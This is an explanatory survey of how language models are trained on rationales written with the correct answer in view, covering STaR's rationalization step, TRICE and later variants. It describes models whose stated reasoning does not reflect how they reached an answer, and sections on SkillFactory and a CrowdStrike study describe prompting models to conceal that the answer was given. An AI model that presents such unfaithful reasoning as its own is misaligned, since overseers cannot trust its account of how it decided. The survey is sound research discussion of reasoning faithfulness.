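# Post-hoc rationalization in training on answer-conditioned rationales

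## What an answer-conditioned rationale is and what can go wrong with it

A rationale, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. An answer-conditioned rationale is one the model writes with the correct answer already in its prompt. Models solve many mathematical, logical and common-sense problems more accurately when they write rationales, so developers want good ones to train them on. Where none exist, a developer can show a model a question and its answer, ask for reasoning that connects the two, delete the answer from the prompt, and train the model on the remaining text. That text reads as if the model had solved the problem without seeing the answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this step to the self-training of language models in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) and called it rationalization.

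In ordinary English, to rationalize is to make up reasons for a conclusion one already holds. Researchers call it post-hoc rationalization when a model's reasoning text justifies an answer that was already fixed instead of working it out. STaR's "rationalization" step may or may not produce that fault, but the shared name makes it easy to assume that it does.

### Why the reasoning is missing

Answers are easier to collect than derivations. An exam comes with a key, and a crowdworker can tick an option in seconds, but a derivation needs someone able to write it and someone else to check it. As a result, expert-verified question-answer pairs are abundant while the derivations connecting them are scarce, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

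Two early projects tried to fill the gap with human-written explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowdworkers explain the labels in a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They had to replace the 11% of explanations that followed empty templates, and still put the error rate of the finished set at 9.62%. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, did the same for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Their software rejected explanations of fewer than four words, but Zelikman and colleagues later found the filler sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times in the newer edition of the explanations.

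In both projects, the workers saw the correct answer before they explained it, so people were writing answer-conditioned rationales before machines were. When Rajani and colleagues gave the human explanations to a question-answering model at test time, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 89.8%, a comparison they called unfair because the writers had known the answers. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that read only the explanation, without the two sentences, and it recovered the label 96.83% of the time. These results don't mean the explanations are bad, since a good argument should point to its conclusion, but text written by someone who knows the answer can very easily reveal it.

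A model can also write its own training examples. In the simplest scheme, developers sample rationales from the model and apply an outcome filter, a rule that keeps a rationale if its final answer is correct, without checking the steps. If the model always gets a question wrong, the filter removes every rationale for it, and the model learns nothing from that question. For such questions, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the model try again.

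### Explaining before or after the prediction

Researchers were comparing explanation-first and answer-first designs well before STaR. Camburu and colleagues built both. In the answer-first design, a network predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. It got 83.96% of labels right, about the same as the 84.01% for a network that generated no explanations. In the explanation-first design, one network generated the explanation and a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%.

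The explanations, by contrast, were better when they came before the label. Camburu and colleagues graded the output for 100 test items by hand and judged 34.68% of explanations correct when the label came first and 49.8% when the explanation came first. (A version with an attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at individual words, reached 64.27%.) The sample is small. The researchers had also tuned the label-first network only for label accuracy, so some of the gap may come from tuning rather than order.

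Rajani and colleagues called the two orders reasoning and rationalization. In reasoning, a language model was given the question, the options and the words "commonsense says", and continued from there. In rationalization, it was given the question, the options, an answer and the word "because". They did not count the rationalizations as common-sense reasoning, since the model had already been given the label when it generated them. But the two kinds of explanation were hard to tell apart. Many pairs were identical or differed only in word order, and crowdworkers who saw only the explanation could guess the answer 42% of the time with either kind.

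Zelikman and colleagues name this work as the inspiration for their own rationalization step and keep its vocabulary, but they use the resulting text differently. The 2019 rationalizing model always has an answer to explain, both in training and in use. STaR removes the answer and trains the model to produce the same text before any answer exists. In effect, text written to follow "because" enters the training set as if it had been written to follow "commonsense says".

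### Three questions behind one word

Someone who dismisses a rationale as mere rationalization could be making any of three complaints, and a text can be guilty of one and innocent of the others:

- Do the steps support the answer?
- Could the model have written the steps without the answer in view?
- Did the steps determine the final answer, or did the hint?

Suppose a prompt contains the equation x³ + x = 222 and its solution, 6. A model can work backwards from 6 to find that 222 is 6 × 37 and that 37 is 6² + 1. It can then write the argument forwards, starting from the fact that the left side equals x(x² + 1). Since 222 equals 6 × (6² + 1), x = 6 is a solution, and it is the only real one because x³ + x grows with x. Working backwards does not make these steps invalid. The derivation is complete, and anyone can check it without knowing how the model found it.

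Even a valid rationale may be one the model could not have written unaided. A solver who factors 222 into 2 × 3 × 37 has a fair chance of spotting the pattern, so the model could probably have written this version without the hint. A rationale that opens with "Try x = 6" is just as valid, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know to try 6. If the solution were a nine-digit number, a model without the hint would almost never open by trying it. In every version, the model had the answer before it wrote any algebra.

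In other rationales, the steps don't lead to the answer. In one of STaR's experiments, the question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasons that people wait for flights at an airport, then concludes that the answer is "train station", the option marked correct in the dataset. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that the model had learned that the hinted option is always right. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) give a similar arithmetic example in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. A model with access to the answer calculates a $10,000 loss on a renovated house, then gives the correct answer, a $70,000 profit, on the next line.

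A model can write bad steps even without a hint. Phan and colleagues also show a rationale that a trained model wrote when given only the question, a puzzle about the lengths of surnames. The model counts five letters in "Grey", then fails to add back two letters that the puzzle had removed, and the two mistakes cancel to give the right answer, 7. An outcome filter keeps such false positives, which are rationales with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning.

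Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The algebra for x = 6 is valid and plausible, but it is an unfaithful account of how the hinted model got its answer because it leaves out the hint. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or range of inputs. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ, and every method would fail a yes-or-no test.

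Correct answers are a poor guide to faithfulness even when no one has given the model a hint. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label rationales from four models. Of 790 rationales with correct answers, the experts judged 185 unfaithful, and a filter that checks only the answer would have kept all 185. Of 393 with wrong answers, they judged 189 faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the method, since they hold that people cannot see a model's internal process and so end up grading plausibility. It is safer to treat the counts as a measure of visible warning signs, such as skipped steps.

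Zelikman and colleagues concede that even without the hint, a model could pick an answer before writing anything and then write a rationale to justify it. A reader can't see this in the text, so detecting it takes experiments on the model.

### Conditioning on the answer by Bayes' rule

Probability gives the question of what a model could have written unaided a precise form. Write x for the question, r for a rationale and y for the correct answer. The question-only distribution, p(r | x), gives the probability of each rationale when the model sees only the question, as it does in use. Some of those rationales lead to the correct answer more often than others, and p(y | x, r) is the chance that a given one does. Bayes' rule combines the two:

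p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The left side is the exact posterior. The denominator, p(y | x), is the model's chance of a correct answer, averaged over every rationale it might write. The rule therefore takes the probability that the model writes a rationale from the question alone and scales it by how likely that rationale is to lead to the correct answer, relative to this average. A rationale that the model would never write unaided still has probability zero.

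Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the rule in *RAVR* to prove that conditioning on the answer raises the share of any group of rationales whose success rate is above the model's average. This is a real gain, but it can fall far short, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model's rationales for some question come in three kinds.

| Kind of rationale | Share from the question alone | Chance of reaching the answer | Product | Share in the exact posterior |
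|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivations | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 10.8% |
| Vague text | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 78.4% |
| Wrong arguments | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 10.8% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.185 | 100% |

Conditioning on the answer makes sound derivations more than five times as common and cuts wrong arguments from 40% to about 11%. Yet almost nine in ten rationales are still not sound, because vague text leads to the answer 25% of the time, above the average of 18.5%, so its share grows too. The theorem in *RAVR* still holds here, because the worth of a rationale is defined there as how probable it makes the answer, and vague text followed by a lucky guess also scores on that measure.

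The last column also describes the rationales that pass an outcome filter. If the model writes many rationales from the question alone and the filter discards those with wrong answers, the remaining rationales follow the exact posterior. False positives are therefore a problem for outcome filtering whether or not the model is given hints.

The number of right answers with wrong reasons depends on how easily a model can hit the answer by luck. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a random guess on a multiple-choice question with five options succeeds about 20% of the time. Phan and colleagues found right answers with wrong reasons much less common on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers, than on their mostly multiple-choice tasks. If vague text and wrong arguments in the example each reached the answer only 1% of the time, sound derivations would make up about 67%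 of what passes the filter. But the model's overall success rate would drop from 18.5% to about 3%, so a correct sample would take about 34 attempts on average instead of five or six. The filter is therefore most trustworthy on the questions where a correct sample takes the most attempts, which are also the questions where giving the model a hint is most tempting.

### What a model writes when it sees the answer

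The hinted distribution, q(r | x, y), is the distribution of rationales a model writes when its prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction about what to do with them. It need not match the exact posterior, because nothing forces the model to reweight its rationales according to Bayes' rule. The model may write a textbook-style justification that it would never have produced from the question alone, or reason as it would have without the answer and change only the last line.

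The notation tends to hide the difference between hinted text and samples from the exact posterior. *STaR* and *RAVR* both write the hinted text as if it came from p(r | x, y), though Lin and colleagues do speak of an approximation. Phan and colleagues distinguish the two and say that they cannot sample the exact posterior directly. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) fine-tunes a model to sample from the posterior, whereas earlier work relied on prompting.

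Training a model to reason backwards from the answer doesn't guarantee that it will. Phan and colleagues tried to train a guide model that could see the answer, then compared its output with what the model writes from the question alone. They used a divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.61 nats (units of information) up to the final-answer section and 42.5 within that section. The guide had copied the ordinary reasoning and inserted the answer, rather than learning to reason backwards. The example of the house with the $70,000 profit came from this guide.

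The distinction matters for training. Phan and colleagues show that if a model trains on rationales drawn from its exact posterior, each update follows, on average, the gradient that raises the log-probability of the correct answer. There is no such guarantee for rationales drawn from the hinted distribution.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much the difference can reduce a trained model's accuracy. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write rationales for 935 mathematics problems, once from the question alone and once after showing it the answer and asking for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the rationales with correct answers from both sets and trained one copy of the model on each. The copy trained on unhinted rationales scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of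 competition problems, and the other scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad-level problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Unhinted rationales that pass this filter are draws from the exact posterior, so the experiment comes close to directly comparing the posterior with the hinted distribution.

Lee and colleagues also varied the instruction while leaving the answer visible. The wording of a prompt cannot change the exact posterior, which depends only on the model, the question and the answer, but it changed the hinted distribution a great deal. When they told the model to derive first and state the answer afterwards, the trained copy scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the loss in score came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, and only about a point came from showing it the answer.

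Peng and colleagues call the underlying problem a train-inference mismatch, because the model that wrote the training rationales could see the answer, while the model trained on them must reason without it. They expect the trained model to pick up a "destination-aware" style, which is linear and confident, explores little, and breaks down when the answer is unknown. Data from Lee and colleagues partly fit that description. Among the hinted training rationales, 47.4% stated the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unhinted ones. After training, with no answer in the prompt, the copy of the model trained on hinted rationales stated its final answer that early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the copy trained on unhinted ones. Stating the answer early can be harmless when it is right, but a model that still has to work out the answer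 can't reliably state it that early.

Lee and colleagues found no penalty on the easiest level of MATH-500 or on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model selects an option without having to derive the answer. CommonsenseQA, one of the main tests in *STaR*, is also multiple-choice.

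## STaR's rationalization step

STaR is a loop in which a language model writes its own training set, trains on it, and then writes a better one. Zelikman and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was small even in 2022. Besides questions and answers, they needed only a few worked examples with rationales (ten for CommonsenseQA).

### One round of the loop

Each round has five steps:

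1. Put the worked examples in front of every training question (this is few-shot prompting) and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale.
4. Keep the new rationales that end in the correct answer, and delete the hint from their prompts.
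5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on both sets of rationales.

The fine-tuned model then starts the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Steps 3 and 4 are the rationalization step. Step 5 fine-tunes the original model each time to avoid overfitting, so a bad rationale from an early round never trains the final model directly. It can still have an indirect effect if the model learns a pattern from it and repeats that pattern in later rounds.

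One of the worked examples is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. In the hinted version of the prompt, the second of five options is "grocery cart (CORRECT)". The rationale underneath is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This rationale comes from an earlier paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and the unhinted prompt contains the same example without the "(CORRECT)" label. The hinted example therefore gives the model a labeled answer with a rationale that doesn't mention the label, which fits Zelikman and colleagues' request for hinted rationales in the same style as ordinary ones.

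The form of the hint depends on the task. For addition problems, the correct sum appears just before the space for the working. For the school math word problems in GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues put the final number in parentheses after the question.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same filter, but passing it is less informative in step 4. In step 2, a correct answer is at least weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, since the model had to reach it without being given the answer. In step 4, the answer is already in the prompt, so a model can pass by writing anything and then copying the labeled option.

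### Rationalization as off-policy sampling

Zelikman and colleagues relate the loop to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce text that earned a high one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a question x with correct answer y, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

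where the model draws the rationale r and its own answer ŷ after seeing only the question. The term 1(ŷ = y) is the answer filter, because it is zero for every wrong answer. Steps 1, 2 and 5 approximate this gradient. One shortcut is that the model always writes its most probable next word instead of sampling. This makes the estimate less noisy but may give a biased picture of the rationales the model could write. The other is that the model takes several training steps on the same batch of text.

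In rationalization, the rationales are sampled from the model with the hint in its prompt. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this distribution may be a better place to search for rationales, and that the step could be framed as an off-policy estimate of the same objective. "Off-policy" means that the training text comes from something other than the model as normally used. Here it comes from the hinted model, which acts as the proposal distribution, the source of candidate rationales.

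The standard way to correct for a different source is to multiply each sample by a weight:

w = p(r, ŷ | x) / q(r, ŷ | x, y)

The numerator is the probability that the model writes this text without the hint, and the denominator is the probability that it does so with the hint. STaR omits this weight and counts every rationale that passes the filter equally. A rationale with a probability of 1 in 100,000 without the hint and 1 in 10 with it would have a weight of 0.0001 instead of 1. If hinted samples with wrong answers count as zero, the average weight equals the model's chance of answering correctly without the hint, provided the hinted model can produce every correct solution that the unhinted one can. This average is close to zero for a question that the model almost never solves without the hint.

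An exact correction would therefore almost cancel the contribution of the hardest questions, which the step is meant to recover. Leaving the weights out preserves that contribution, but the model then imitates the hinted distribution, and the update no longer estimates the gradient of the model's expected reward. Zelikman and colleagues offer the off-policy reading as a possible framing and leave the details to future work. They also point out that the model was already most confident about the unhinted rationales, which therefore give a weaker training signal than the hinted ones, at least in the first round. Hinted text may thus affect the model more than its share of the training set suggests.

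### Results on three tasks

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on the two tasks where Zelikman and colleagues report final scores with and without rationalization.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

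In 2022, STaR's 72.5% on CommonsenseQA nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger than GPT-J. These scores are now of historical interest. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reached 77.0% on GSM8K with a more efficient version of the loop and a model half the size of GPT-J.

Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 questions in the development set. In the final run, 8.5% of the training questions, roughly 830, entered the training set through a hinted rationale. Rationalization also indirectly increased the share of training questions that the model solved without a hint, which was 78.2%, compared with 69.7% in the run that never used hints. Half of the growth in the training set therefore came from questions that the model had learned to answer unaided.

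The gain from rationalization depended on whether the fine-tuning prompts included worked examples. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out, accuracy was 60.9% without rationalization and 69.9% with it, a gain of 9 points. Including them raised both scores and narrowed the gap to 3.7 points. The worked examples therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit as the hinted rationales.

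On GSM8K, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with rationalization, or about 8 of the 1,319 test questions, and Zelikman and colleagues do not call the difference substantial. In their preprint, 0.5% of the training questions came from rationalization, and the run with rationalization took 10 more rounds than the 36 of the run without it. The published version gives these figures as 1.2% and 12 rounds, with the same accuracies. With either set of figures, the extra training could account for a difference this small.

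Rationalization had its largest effect on addition. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right from worked examples alone, and 32% after one round of training with rationalization. It also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it generally did badly on each length until it had mastered the one below. After 16 rounds with rationalization, it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working. Some of the speed came from longer training. The runs with rationalization began with 300 training steps, which made the model overfit to one-digit sums if it had no hinted examples of longer ones.

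### Why the gain differs by task

In the addition task, the model writes its working in a fixed scratchpad format. For 624 + 259, it adds the columns from right to left, writing 3, then 83, then 883. If the prompt includes 883 as a hint, the model can copy those digits and only has to work out the carries. But the format allows only one correct scratchpad for each sum, so a correct scratchpad is the same with or without the hint, and training on it teaches the right procedure. Filtering by final answer also works well here, because a wrong scratchpad was extremely likely to end in a wrong answer. Zelikman and colleagues add that this held less strongly for hinted scratchpads, as one would expect when the model can copy the total.

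The filter offers much less protection against bad rationales on CommonsenseQA. Blind guessing succeeds one time in five, and simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% without any reasoning. Many different texts can precede any given option, and once an option is labeled "(CORRECT)", the filter tests little more than whether the model copied it.

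Accuracy on CommonsenseQA still rose, and there are at least two possible reasons. The hinted rationales may have taught the model something about how to reason. But each one also pairs a hard question with its correct answer, and training on such pairs can help even without rationales. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised GPT-J's accuracy from 20.9% to 60.0%. Zelikman and colleagues report no run in which the hard questions came with their answers but no rationales, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

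On GSM8K, the hints produced very few rationales. If the answer filter is what kept the other questions out of the training set, GPT-J usually reached a wrong answer even when the correct one was given in parentheses after the question. These problems take two to eight calculations, and the final number alone doesn't show which ones. Because the model trained on so few hinted rationales, the tiny gain is weak evidence about whether they help with mathematics.

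On GSM8K, too, the model reached some right answers through wrong working. It usually took as many calculation steps as the human solution or fewer. When it took far fewer, Zelikman and colleagues found that it had typically made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. Sometimes, though, the shorter solution was valid. In one problem about drinks bottles, the human solution halves the number in each category and adds the results, while the model halved the total of 180.

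Instead of giving the model a hint, researchers can let it try the problem again. Zelikman and colleagues tried this by sampling more often and at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, but the resulting models were worse than those trained without rationalization. More of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and on addition the scratchpads became meaningless. Sampling ten outputs also took about ten times as long as sampling one. Hints therefore worked better than extra attempts for GPT-J, though this result reflects the poor quality of the extra attempts as much as the quality of the hinted text.

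### Correct answers with empty reasons

The appendices to *STaR* contain dozens of rationales, many of them poor. Zelikman and colleagues sort the failures on CommonsenseQA into types. Every example has the correct final answer, so the filter would have kept them.

In the most important type, called "question implies answer", the model restates the question as a requirement and asserts that the chosen option meets it. For example, when asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model writes that the answer must be something one gets from learning about science, that learning about science "would increase knowledge", and that the answer is therefore increased knowledge. It does not explain why this answer is better than "see things differently", another of the options.

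A rarer and worse type is circular, with the answer included in the premise. In one problem, a singer at a concert catches his foot on a wire, and the model must say what small thing happens to him. It says the answer must be "something that would cause the singer to stumble" and concludes that the answer is "stumble". In other cases the model makes a true but useless remark. For example, it argues that a small dog is probably barking up a tree because "Squirrels are not small dogs."

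These cases cannot all be attributed to hints, because Zelikman and colleagues collected them across their experiments and do not say that each came from rationalization. The worked examples also follow a similar pattern. In one, the reasoning is that the answer must require cable, that cable provides satellite channels to televisions, and that the answer is therefore television. The middle step adds a fact, but GPT-J often copied the pattern without including such a fact.

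The best evidence on hinted text is a random sample of ten rationalizations that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues observe that many have the form "the answer must have certain properties, this option has them, so this is the answer". They say this is a normal way to argue, but that because the model had just got these questions wrong, it "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". They also judge the hinted rationales about as good as the ones the same model wrote without hints, though those were weak themselves.

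Three of the ten rationales go straight from the restated question to the answer. For example, when the question asks what would easily hide a snake, the rationale restates that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, then gives thick forest. Another question asks where a courthouse is likely to be in an American town. Its rationale discusses the capital city, which is one of the wrong options, and then concludes with the labeled answer, "center of town".

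That last case resembles the Billy example, where the argument pointed to an airport and the answer was "train station". Zelikman and colleagues call this hint short-cutting and link it to a training variant that left hints in part of the data. They used the variant in some experiments because the model slowly got worse at rationalizing if they dropped the worked examples after the first round. GPT-J wrote the courthouse rationale before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the mismatch between argument and answer doesn't require such training. Few-shot prompting with labeled examples may be enough to produce it.

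Zelikman and colleagues find the official answer to the Billy question surprising and list the question among the dataset's ambiguous ones. Someone whose wife is flying in from France would more naturally wait at an airport. The rationale makes a reasonable case for that answer, then switches to the official one. Rationalization is especially exposed to bad labels like this because a sensible model will fail a question whose official answer is wrong or arbitrary, and every question it fails goes to the hinted step.

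### What the crowdworkers judged

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each worker saw ten questions from a set of 50. For each question, they ranked one rationale from GPT-J before STaR training, one from GPT-J after it, and one that a person had written for the dataset of Rajani and colleagues. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR-trained model's rationale above the original model's (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one (p < 0.001).

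This result does not show that rationalization produces good reasoning. According to an appendix, the trained model in the study was trained without rationalization, so its training data included no hinted text. The instructions also told workers to accept the given answer, even if another was more reasonable, and to rank the rationales by "how well they justify the correct answer". The workers had no information about faithfulness, so their rankings measured only plausibility, on which a post-hoc rationalization could do very well.

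The comparison with people is even weaker. The human rationale for a question about where fungus grows was the filler sentence about rivers and valleys, with "the answer is cave" added at the end. Zelikman and colleagues say they do not take the result as a sign of human-level rationales, and attribute it to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

### Bias and faithfulness

STaR strengthens whatever reasoning leads to the answers in the dataset. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the loop will amplify any prejudice that helps predict those answers. Rationalization makes this worse because biased answers that the model might not have reached by itself are "in a sense, pulled out of the model". When the dataset's answer reflects a stereotype and the model gives a different one, the model is prompted to justify the stereotyped answer.

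Zelikman and colleagues report some encouraging signs. Asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the trained model reasoned that sunglasses go in purses and did not mention her sex. But they also write that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to ensure that rationales reflect a model's internal processing, and that a model that settled on an answer first could "generate unbiased rationales while selecting answers in a biased way". Such a model would write the same sunglasses rationale, so the example is not reliable evidence that the answer was unbiased. A better test would change "woman" to "man" and check whether the answer changes. Zelikman and colleagues call for a much more thorough study.

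Zelikman and colleagues respond to the general worry about post-hoc rationalization by pointing out that rationales raise accuracy. STaR beat their model fine-tuned to answer directly by 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA, and earlier experiments on chain-of-thought prompting also found that writing a rationale before the answer improves the answer. This is a fair argument against the view that rationales have no effect on answers, but it only concerns averages. The model trained on answers alone already got 60% of the questions right, and on many of those the STaR model may have had its answer before it began to write. Zelikman and colleagues accept this limit and say that it remains hard to tell how faithful the rationale for any particular answer is.

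In the published version, Zelikman and colleagues add a paragraph on bad rationales that reach correct answers. Training on these may lower performance simply by adding errors to the data, or it may teach the model tricks that work on a few questions and fail elsewhere. They suggest checking the reasoning itself with a trained verifier, but did not try this. They expect the problem to be worst on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

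### Which later versions keep the step

Versions of STaR from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use rationalization. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh and colleagues prioritize training questions that the model has not seen recently and often gets wrong, and mix in easier ones while the model is still weak. They use rationalization on four benchmarks where the model picks from a short list of answers, but not on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of mathematical word problems, because there it "meaningfully degrades performance". This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that training on hinted rationales hurt performance on hard mathematics but not on multiple-choice tests.

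Koh and colleagues also note that versions of STaR that draw more than two samples per question, including Google's ReST-EM, omit rationalization. Their own two baselines allow a rough comparison, since one gives the model two attempts per question, with a hint on the second if rationalization is on, while the other gives it five attempts and no hints.

| Benchmark | Two attempts | Five attempts, no hints |
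|---|---|---|
| ARC-C, science (hint on retry) | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (hint on retry) | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| CLadder, causal reasoning (hint on retry) | 94.2% | 80.0% |
| ANLI, textual inference (hint on retry) | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K (no hints) | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| SVAMP (no hints) | 74.0% | 75.0% |

The two-attempt version scores higher than the five-attempt version wherever it has a hint and lower elsewhere. Hints may help on tasks with a short list of answers, but extra attempts on such tasks also let in more lucky guesses, which could lower the five-attempt version's scores regardless of the hint. The runs used a single random seed, and CLadder scores ranged from about 52% to 96% across similar methods. Accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of kept rationales on four datasets and found that prioritizing harder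 questions raised the rate of false positives by 9% on average.

*See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) adapts STaR's loop to models that answer questions about images. It drops rationalization of the correct answer because this can produce rationales that look correct but contain flawed reasoning. In the paper's example, the model is asked which of two pictured animals is camouflaged in a sandy desert, a lizard (a) or a polar bear (b). Without a hint, the model correctly explains that the lizard suits the desert and the polar bear suits snow, then picks (b). With (a) marked as correct, it writes that the polar bear is adapted to a sandy desert, and picks (a). Filtering by final answer discards the first rationale, which is right about both animals, and keeps the second.

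Sharma and colleagues' method shows the model the answer only for questions it has already solved, and asks it to explain why the other options are wrong. With LLaVA, the method beat STaR in three of four subject areas, but STaR won in natural science, by 53.9% to 50.5%. They attribute STaR's win to a shortcut that rationalization makes possible, though they acknowledge that STaR had more training data.

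*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) makes use of failed attempts without giving the model a hint. It trains the model on its correct solutions and also trains it to judge whether a solution is correct, using the failed attempts as examples of wrong ones. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on competition mathematics was about the same as STaR's (49.8% against 49.5%), but the model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

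Other developers keep the hint and try to remove its traces. *SkillFactory* (2025), a method for training models in habits such as retrying a failed solution, uses hints for questions that are too hard for the model, forbids it to mention them, and discards any response that contains the word "hint". In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike built on *AdaSTaR* to train a model that sorts security alerts into malicious and benign. With ordinary hints, the model often wrote that the answer was provided and must therefore be correct. They told it not to reveal that it knew the answer, had a second model score each rationale from 1 to 5 on whether it read as independent analysis, and kept those that scored 3 or more.

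The full self-training stage raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 76.0%, but Khanna and colleagues did not test it without rationalization. The second model checks that a rationale cites specific evidence from the alert, which would screen out some of the empty reasoning in *STaR*'s appendices, but it does not check whether the same evidence would have led the model to the same verdict without the hint. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often find evidence for either.

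## TRICE and ReST-EM, two Google studies of answer hints

In 2023, two teams at Google modified STaR's loop to rely less on the answer hint. Phan and colleagues used the hint only to write a first rationale for each question, and did not use it at all for mathematics. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left it out in *Beyond Human Data* because it led to too many correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

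Both methods are versions of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the rationales. The current model fills in the rationales, a training step refits the model to the completed data, and the cycle repeats.

### Training on the exact posterior

Phan and colleagues call their method TRICE, short for "Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization". It aims to raise the log-probability of the correct answer, counting every rationale that the model might write on the way to it:

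log p(y | x) = log Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

The sum is over all rationales r. Phan and colleagues take the answer from the end of the rationale, so p(y | x, r) is 1 if the rationale ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The exact posterior is then the question-only distribution with the wrong-answer rationales removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1.

Only p(r | x) changes as the model trains. The derivative of each term in the sum is the term itself times ∇ log p(r | x), and the logarithm divides everything by the total, p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, a term divided by that total is the exact posterior probability of its rationale, so

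∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x, y) ∇ log p(r | x)

To follow this gradient, a developer draws rationales from the exact posterior and trains the model to make them more probable.

The logarithm also changes how much hard questions count. For one question, STaR's objective is the expected reward, p(y | x), and its gradient is p(y | x) times the gradient above. A question that the model solves half the time therefore gets 50 times the weight of one that it solves 1% of the time. Phan and colleagues argue that this can lead a model to give up on questions it can't yet solve. TRICE's objective weights the two questions equally. The importance weights that STaR omits average p(y | x), so including them would have nearly eliminated the influence of its hardest questions. Under TRICE's objective, these weights are divided by p(y | x) and average 1 however hard the question is. Hard questions can therefore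 keep their influence without a departure from the exact posterior. Correct samples are still difficult to get, since a question with a 1% success rate takes about 100 attempts for each one.

### One stored rationale per question

TRICE spreads these attempts over the whole training run:

1. Store one rationale for each training question.
2. Pick a batch of questions and have the current model write a new rationale for each, from the question alone.
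3. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Train on the batch's stored rationales, skipping any question that has no correct one, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a special case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In general, the algorithm accepts a new sample with a probability that depends on how well the old and new samples explain the data. When answers are either right or wrong, this rule reduces to accepting every correct rationale. If the model never changed, the stored rationale would be a draw from the exact posterior after the first replacement. Because the model does change, a rationale stored for a long time is somewhat out of date.

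The hint can appear only in step 1. Phan and colleagues used it for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, most of them multiple-choice. To generate the starting rationales, they gave the model the question and the correct answer, then told it to think step by step. The model writes every later rationale without seeing the answer, so the hinted rationales are gradually replaced.

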